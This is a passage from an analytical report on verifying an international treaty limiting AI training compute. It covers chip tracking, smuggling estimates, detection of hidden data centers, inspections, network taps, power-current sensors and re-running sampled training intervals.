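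The traced share is high because ownership is concentrated. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 14.3 million, or 71 percent of the total, at the end of 2025. CoreWeave had about 850,000 more and xAI 550,000, which brings the sum to 15.7 million. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belonged to Chinese customers as a group and 3.4 million to everyone else.

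Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder too, leaving "on the order of a million chips unaccounted for". They treat that as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, but the bound is very loose. It would allow a secret site almost as big as Colossus 2, the largest known AI data center, which has 1.1 million H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI. At 40 percent of peak speed, a million H100-equivalents would reach even the 10²⁷ limit in 29 days.

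The remainder is also a small difference between two large and uncertain numbers. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that in April its researchers found they had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category, which had inflated both that category and the world total by around a million H100-equivalents. That bookkeeping error was as large as the whole quantity that Koopmanschap and Barten think could be hidden.

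Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates who owns the chips but does not establish where they are or who uses them, and Epoch AI's database of data centers covers only about 46 percent of the world's capacity. A state that wanted to cheat on a treaty could direct a company within its borders to move some of its chips to an undeclared site, and those chips would still count as traced. For the bound to work as Koopmanschap and Barten intend, inspectors would have to match each owner's chips to declared buildings.

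Smuggling gives some idea of how well chip tracking works against people trying to defeat it. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI computing capacity. Indictments and news reports describe nearly 300,000 diverted or missing H100-equivalents, though courts have not tested most of the allegations.

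The interval is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI assumes that authorities and journalists have detected between 10 and 80 percent of it. It estimated the total in two ways, from the number of chips that left legitimate supply chains and from the number of chips that dealers in China were selling. The median estimates were about 530,000 and 700,000 chips. The agreement is reassuring, but both estimates depend heavily on assumptions about what reporters and prosecutors missed.

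Customs records provide another check that doesn't require access to either country's buildings. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but it doesn't show which buildings the servers went to.

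These totals are already old. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by Josh You and a colleague at Epoch AI, finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the accumulated stock has grown at the same rate, it will reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, and if the same 5 percent is unaccounted for, the possible hidden stock will have grown from one million to 2.5 million. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The same page puts 72 percent of the computing capacity sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself.

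A treaty could improve on this record by tracking every new chip from the factory. This is realistic because the supply chain is narrow. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory those chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten do not think a secret factory could produce frontier chips today. If tracking worked, verifiers would need to search thoroughly only once, when the treaty began.

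That search would still have to cover tens of millions of existing H100-equivalents. Huawei's chips go from the factory to the customer inside China, so foreign governments would need China's cooperation to count them. Chip accounting is a promising way to verify a treaty, but it depends on sales records, customs data and access to factories, so its success would not show that sensors can find a hidden site.

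### Smaller runs and scattered sites

The number of chips a cheating state needs is also falling. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate it falls by a factor of about 23 in three years:

2^(36 ÷ 8) ≈ 23

A model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would then take about 4 × 10²³. Training it in 100 days would require about 130 H100-equivalents instead of about 3,000, few enough to fit in a shipping container or two.

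Outsiders would have little chance of detecting the research behind this decline. Scher cites a 2025 analysis of the new methods in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It found that researchers had developed about half of those methods with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small.

The decline may be slower for a state working in secret. Scher also cites evidence that several of the most important methods help large training runs more than small ones, and developers report that many ideas that work in small experiments fail at scale. A secret project would therefore need a bigger cluster to learn which of its ideas work at scale, and that cluster would be easier to detect.

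Spreading a run over several sites makes each of them smaller. Newer training methods make this easier by letting each group of chips work alone for longer before exchanging results. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used such a method to train a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using machines on three continents. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, this took:

6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP

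That is well below the threshold of every proposed ban and far smaller than a frontier run, but it is six times the level at which Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring. It is also now two years old, so it is better evidence that the method works than of the method's limits.

Spreading out does not help a cheating state in every respect. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents divided among 100 sites would need 100 buildings, each with its own staff, deliveries and power supply. If an observer had an independent 1 percent chance of finding each site, the chance of finding at least one would be:

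1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent

The importance of finding a hidden data center would depend on the treaty. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, an undeclared site with 1,000 H100-equivalents would be a serious violation by itself. If the treaty instead set a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, the same site might be a harmless company cluster, and the observer would have to show that it was working with 99 others.

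### One hidden site among thousands of buildings

A search for small sites has to cover many buildings, and most of the suspicious ones will be innocent. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 30,000 candidates, the upper estimate for data centers above 0.1 megawatts worldwide, and that one is a hidden AI site. Suppose also that a test flags a hidden site 90 percent of the time and an innocent site 1 percent of the time. No one has demonstrated a test this good for small data centers.

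The test will flag about 300 innocent sites (29,999 × 0.01). The chance that any particular flagged site is the hidden one is:

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 300) ≈ 0.3 percent

If analysts then apply a second test of the same quality to the flagged sites, and its errors are independent of the first test's, it clears all but about three of the innocent ones. The chance that a site flagged by both tests is the hidden data center rises to about 21 percent.

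| Tests that a site must fail | Innocent sites still flagged | Chance that a flagged site is the hidden one | Chance that the hidden site is among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 300 | 0.3% | 90% |
| Two | 3 | 21% | 81% |
| Three | 0.03 | 96% | 73% |

Each extra test makes a false accusation less likely but also makes the verifier more likely to miss the hidden site. After three tests, the verifier can be fairly sure that any site still flagged is a hidden data center, but it would miss the hidden site more than a quarter of the time.

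Independent tests are also hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten describe photographs and power records as independent, because a building that looks normal may still draw an abnormal amount of electricity. But both methods work less well on smaller sites, and a state that has worked to defeat one has probably thought about the other. A second photograph of the cooling equipment would add even less, because a supermarket that looked like a data center in the first photograph would look like one in the second too.

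The number of candidates may also be set far too low, because a hidden site need not resemble a data center and the United States alone has millions of commercial buildings. With three million candidates, two independent tests would leave 300 false alarms, and a flagged building would again have only about a 0.3 percent chance of being the right one. The American bomb-detection network could tolerate 111 earlier alerts because its chemists had a nearly conclusive test for debris, but nobody has a comparable test for identifying a data center from the outside of a building.

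### What intelligence agencies might add

The best reply is that governments would narrow the search first, rather than start with 30,000 equally likely buildings. Intelligence agencies begin with intercepted messages, financial records, purchases of unusual equipment and informants, and use satellites to check the leads these produce.

If an informant narrows the search to ten buildings, one of which is certainly the hidden site, the same single test would flag that site 90 percent of the time and would wrongly flag an average of only 0.09 other buildings. A flagged building would then have about a 91 percent chance of being the right one. A sensor that is useless for searching a whole country can therefore be very good at checking a tip. The faint sounds of the first Soviet bomb similarly became useful once debris had shown analysts which days to examine.

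Informants, like satellites, are most useful against large sites, because more people know about them. Suppose each person who knows about a site has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of telling a foreign government in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so that year is about 39 percent if 500 people know and 2 percent if 20 do.

Scher puts whistleblowers first among the ways to find covert AI projects and suggests paying them, as an American program does for reports of financial fraud. That program gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Offering asylum to an informant's family might also help. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people, perhaps fewer, have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough that agencies could notice if some of them disappeared from public work. That advantage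 may not last, because AI systems, which do not defect, are taking over more of the research.

Intelligence agencies may already be able to find sites that public researchers cannot. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge this possibility, which could shift their range in the verifier's favor. But secret capabilities are hard to rely on when judging a treaty in advance, and the agencies' record is mixed. Before 1991 they underestimated Iraq's nuclear program, and in 2003 the American and British governments went to war over Iraqi weapons that did not exist.

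On the public evidence, premise 6 is plausible for a site much larger than 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would be difficult to build, supply and staff in secret. That makes violating the 10²⁷ limit risky, though a site of exactly 100,000 could still reach the limit in less than a year. The premise fails for clusters of a few hundred or a few thousand H100-equivalents, which could break the lowest limits and which a state could hide from every sensor discussed here. The verifier's best chance of finding one would be to learn of a missing shipment of chips or hear from someone willing to talk.

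## What inspection and measurement inside data centers add

An observer outside a declared data center can estimate how much computing power it holds, but a verifier has to go inside, with the owner's permission, to learn what the chips are computing. Wasil and colleagues sort verification methods by the access they need. Satellites and informants need none, while inspections require the suspected state to let inspectors in. Methods built into the chips require chip-making countries to agree on a design, and chips already in use would lack the new features.

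Much of the balloons' appeal was that they could be flown without the target country's permission. A state that has agreed to inspections can later withdraw its consent. Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, but it and the United States continued to watch each other by satellite.

### What inspectors can see for themselves

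A visit would settle several of the questions that made Huawei's site at Horinger hard to assess. An inspector can read the model numbers on the chips, see how many racks are full, and compare serial numbers with the owner's declared inventory. Checking every server is unnecessary. If a share p of the servers differs from the declaration and the inspector examines n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is:

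1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 percent of the servers are wrong, examining 300 gives about a 95 percent chance of finding one, whether the site has 3,000 servers or 30,000.

A server that is training a model looks the same as one that is answering questions. Wasil and colleagues think inspections could probably detect forbidden training only if the chips kept logs of their activity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, but labor-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year. At that rate, visiting each of 1,000 data centers once would take more than 55 years.

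The superpowers turned to inspection when they wanted limits that satellites could not check. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a whole class of ground-launched missiles, many of them on mobile launchers. Inspectors visited bases and watched the missiles being destroyed. For 13 years, American inspectors also monitored the gate of a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk. The factory was still allowed to make the SS-25, whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20, so the Americans X-rayed missiles leaving the factory. START I also provided for continuous monitoring at certain factories.

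In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues cite the INF Treaty as an agreement that new verification methods helped make possible. Politics mattered at least as much, since Mikhail Gorbachev accepted inspections that earlier Soviet leaders had refused.

### A gate for data

A missile has to leave its factory by road or rail, but a finished AI model can leave a data center through a cable. The closest equivalent to the gate at Votkinsk is therefore a network tap, a device that copies or records the data passing through a cable.

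*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes how taps could work without giving the verifier the data. A device on each cable to the outside world computes a hash of everything that passes through. A hash is a short string of characters that changes if the data changes but cannot be used to reconstruct the data. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the owner keeps the data. Later the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the owner has to produce the matching data for a confidential check.

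By the same sampling formula, if the owner has misreported one record in 1,000, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic the site handles. The tap would make it harder to get a secretly trained model out of the data center, but it would not stop the training itself. Cankaya and colleagues have designed the tap but do not have a working device. They expect a demonstration to take a small team of engineers a few months.

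The taps are useful only if the data has no other way out. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), the result of three weeks' research, surveys the other routes, which include radio, power lines and even sound in the cooling pipes. It proposes metal enclosures, jammers, sensors and unannounced inspections, at an estimated cost in parts of less than 1 percent of the cluster's price. These defenses would not block every signal, but they might hold a hidden channel to a few thousand bits per second. At 5,000 bits per second, a model with 70 billion parameters of one byte each would take more than three years to send:

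(70 billion × 8 bits) ÷ 5,000 bits per second ≈ 112 million seconds

An employee could carry the same model out on a storage drive in a few minutes, so guards at the door would matter as much as the electronics.

### Measuring the current beside the chips

A verifier also wants to catch secret work while it is happening. Some disguises defeated the programs that had learned from labeled examples of training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead tried a program that learned only what the permitted work looked like and raised an alarm at anything else.

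Kimpson clamped a probe to a supply cable of a single H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A program flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second samples that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In another test, the chip switched between declared inference and bursts of training. The program caught all 188 bursts, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

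One false alarm is not enough to establish a rate. But if each chip in a cluster of 100,000 produced one every 8.8 hours, the verifier would receive more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. A large secret run would set off thousands of sensors at once, so the verifier could perhaps ignore isolated alarms, though nobody has tested this on a real cluster.

The method also depends on a recording that contains only permitted work. Kimpson added about 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold. The program then missed one kind of disguised training completely, and its response to permitted work did not reveal the problem. The verifier would therefore have to control what the chips ran during the recording. An honest owner who later introduced a new kind of permitted work would set off constant alarms until the verifier recorded that work too.

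### Re-running a sample of the declared work

Even a perfect sensor would not show that a permitted training run was as small as its owner declared. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe a way to check by repeating randomly chosen parts of the run. Combined with the hashes that Harack and colleagues recommend, it would work like this:

1. During training, the owner saves a copy of the model at regular intervals. The verifier receives a hash of each copy, and of the code and training data, so the owner cannot change the record later without being caught.
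2. When the run is over, the owner declares what was done. The verifier chooses several intervals at random, each lying between two consecutive copies.
3. The owner loads the code, the data and the two copies for each chosen interval onto a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides have secured. The verifier supplies and operates the chips. The owner controls what information leaves the room.
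4. The verifier checks that everything matches the hashes, starts from the earlier copy and repeats the training.
5. The result should closely match the later copy. It may not match exactly, because the same calculation can come out slightly differently on different chips.
6. Only the verdict leaves the cluster.

Suppose a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP is divided into 1,000 intervals and the owner has faked 10 percent of them. Re-running 29 intervals chosen at random gives about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one fake (1 − 0.9²⁹). This repeats 2.9 percent of the computation and would take about eight days on 1,000 H100-equivalents at 40 percent of peak speed. If the run were divided into 10,000 shorter intervals, re-running 29 would take less than a day, but the owner would have to store 10,000 copies of the model, or about 20,000 terabytes for a model with a trillion parameters.

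A clever cheater would fake far less than 10 percent of the intervals. Baker and colleagues describe an attack that joins the records of different training runs and presents them as one. Only the interval at the join is false, and checking 29 of 1,000 intervals would have a 2.9 percent chance of including it. The verifier would therefore need a test that takes little compute and can be run on every interval, such as looking for a sudden jump in the model's parameters.

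Another trick is to write code that appears to train the model but actually copies in results prepared beforehand. The verifier can make this harder by requiring the run to start from random numbers and use the data in a random order, neither of which the owner can choose. A serious gap is that this rule does not fit reinforcement learning, because the model produces its own training data as it goes. Baker and colleagues also report that experimental tests of these defenses have been limited.

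Inference is easier to check. The verifier can repeat a random sample of answers, and the small differences between chips appear cheap to control.

### Accounting for the rest of the time

Re-running shows that the declared work took place, but not that the chips did nothing else. Baker and colleagues suggest working out how much of the chips' time the declared work explains:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × best realistic share of peak)

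Suppose a site with 81,000 H100-equivalents runs for 30 days, a total of 58.3 million chip-hours, and its owner declares 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP of work. At 40 percent of peak speed, this work would take 48.6 million chip-hours. The other 9.7 million would be enough for a secret run of 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But if the owner's software reached only 33 percent of peak, the declared work would have taken all 30 days, leaving no time for a secret run.

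The verifier could ask to see the software or look for unexpected patterns in the current. Even so, Baker and colleagues think measurements from outside the chips suit agreements that can tolerate a small undeclared share of computing. An agreement with a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP cannot tolerate that undeclared share.

If doubts remain, Koopmanschap and Barten propose that the owner switch the chips off while inspectors confirm that they stay off. Checking that a chip is off is much easier than checking what a running chip is computing, but a shutdown is expensive for an innocent owner.

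### Which methods are ready

| Method | Access needed | Question it helps answer | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites, informants and other intelligence | None | Are there undeclared sites? | In use for other treaties |
| Visits by inspectors | Entry | How many chips are there, and of what type? | Ready, but labor-intensive |
| Taps on outside cables | Entry and installed devices | What data goes in and out? | Designed but not built |
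| Current sensors beside the chips | Entry and installed devices | Are the chips doing only declared work? | Tested on single chips |
| Re-running samples | Code, data and saved models, on a trusted cluster | Did the declared work take place? | Limited experiments |
| Chips that record or restrict their own work | Control over the hardware | What has each chip computed? | Some features exist, with doubtful security |

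Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on what data centers compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Scher reached a similar view in June 2026. Interviews, whistleblower programs and ordinary intelligence work would be straightforward to implement, but checking how chips are used still needs significant research.

The two reports from 2025 differ more over the chips themselves. Some leading chips already offer confidential computing, which lets them run an agreed program on encrypted data and sign the result. Harack and colleagues think this feature could allow a rapid rollout. Baker and colleagues expect current versions to be hackable, because researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of major companies' chips. Hardware flaws usually cannot be repaired after manufacture, and replacing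 four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

The doubts are more persuasive for a treaty between the United States and China. The opponent would be a state with far more resources than those researchers and might have influence over the company that designed the chips. Sensors and taps avoid part of this problem because engineers can add them to existing chips, and both governments can examine the designs.

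### Where to send the inspectors

None of these instruments will find an undeclared data center. Satellites and other intelligence can help check that the list of declared sites is complete, and anything suspicious they find gives inspectors a place to visit.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's dispute with North Korea in 1992 and 1993 followed this pattern. North Korea had declared that it had separated plutonium only once. Chemical samples taken by inspectors suggested that it had done so several times, and American satellite photographs showed two undeclared sites that appeared to hold nuclear waste. When the agency asked to visit the sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency then reported it to the United Nations Security Council. The photographs could not secure access, but they let the agency request visits to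 specific sites, and North Korea's refusal was itself evidence against it.

The 1996 nuclear test ban would use the same sequence if it came into force. Distant sensors would detect a suspicious event, and inspectors could then search up to 1,000 square kilometers for proof that it was nuclear.

Six of the eight AI proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include challenge inspections, which are visits demanded at short notice. The usual model is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows them at any facility in any member state and gives that state no right to refuse. Scher notes that no state has ever requested one. The threat of inspection may have deterred cheating, or governments may have been reluctant to accuse another state so publicly.

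Three of the convention's rules would work differently for AI:

- **Blocking a visit.** A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's executive council vote to stop it. The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues does the reverse, since no visit can begin without the council's consensus.
- **Delay.** The host can take up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country to let them into the site, long enough for a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents to finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. But removing more than a thousand servers unnoticed would be difficult, especially if inspectors were already watching the exits.
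- **Protecting secrets.** The host may cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers. That is reasonable when inspectors are looking for chemicals, but an AI treaty that copied the rule would let the host hide the evidence.

A challenge inspection is therefore much better suited to finding a hidden data center than to proving that a training run took place there.

### Inspection and secrets

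In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that monitoring creates a dilemma. It must reveal enough to convince one state that another is complying, but not so much that it endangers the state under inspection. An agreement is possible only if:

least access that would reassure the verifier ≤ most access the inspected state can safely give

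If this condition fails, two states may keep arming even though both would prefer a treaty. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this problem in the interwar and Cold War arms races, and in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq's fears had some basis, since American intelligence had used the United Nations inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi security services, as press reports revealed in 1999.

The danger may be greater for AI than for nuclear weapons, because someone could steal a model by copying it, while an inspector who sees a warhead cannot take it away. A verifier's equipment might also carry hidden parts for spying or sabotage. Some data centers will do work for armies and intelligence agencies, which will not want foreigners near them.

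The main reply is that better methods can provide more assurance without exposing more secrets. American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while covers hid the warheads' design. Hashes and trusted clusters are similarly meant to let a verifier confirm that an AI training run was permitted without seeing the model. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides guard against hidden parts by using devices with the same simple, open designs and taking apart a random sample.

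This reply is promising for commercial data centers, but it relies on equipment that nobody has built or tested against a hostile state. The reply is weaker for military data centers, whose locations may be secret. Harack and colleagues suggest studying data centers in containers that armed forces could move to undisclosed places after inspection. That might protect the site, but it would make remote monitoring harder, because an analyst who found an unlisted data center could not tell whether it was a violation or a permitted secret site.

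States can also reduce the problem by choosing rules that require less sensitive information. Baker and colleagues point out that declaring who owns the chips reveals much less than declaring what they are used for.

### Capping capacity or capping training

A treaty could limit how much computing capacity a data center has, or limit the size of the training runs that it carries out. The two designs need very different access:

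| | Cap on capacity | Cap on training runs |
|---|---|---|
| What the verifier must learn | Number and type of chips | What the chips have computed |
| Access inside | Visits when chips arrive or leave, with cameras and seals in between | Continuous measurement, plus code, data and saved models for re-running |
| Most sensitive information at risk | Location and size of the site | Models and training methods |
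| What satellites can check | Undeclared sites, and rough capacity at declared ones | Undeclared sites |
| Readiness | Mostly existing methods | Several methods still in development |
| Effect on permitted work | Limits inference as well as training | Leaves inference largely free |

A capacity cap resembles the older nuclear agreements because it limits objects that inspectors can count. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses numbered seals that show whether anyone has opened a container of nuclear material, and similar seals could go on server racks. Inspectors would still have to return when the owner replaced old chips.

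A cap on each site is not enough, because several sites can work on one training run. A cap on a country's total capacity would have to be extremely low. About 80,000 H100-equivalents running at 40 percent of peak can reach 10²⁷ FLOP, the largest of the proposed limits, in a year. The United States had roughly 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and would have to give up more than 99 percent of them to rule out a run of that size by counting chips alone.

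A workable capacity cap would therefore apply to each site and restrict the traffic between sites. Five of the eight proposals include some limit on the speed or delay of connections. A verifier would need taps or other controls on the cables to enforce such a limit, so even this design requires some measurement inside data centers. Training methods that exchange data less often would make the limit harder to set.

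Negotiators could combine the two caps by letting small sites operate freely and larger ones only under inspection. The draft by Scher and colleagues is an extreme version that would require monitoring from 16 H100s upward. A higher threshold would leave more computing unmonitored but reduce the number of sites to inspect.

This arrangement would also give owners a reason to keep admitting inspectors, because a state that withdrew its consent would have to switch off its large sites. Satellites could be used to check for this by detecting moving fans and water vapor. This method would be good at detecting a 170-megawatt site that kept running at full power, but it could easily miss one that kept 1 percent of its chips on, which would be enough to reach 10²⁵ FLOP within a year.
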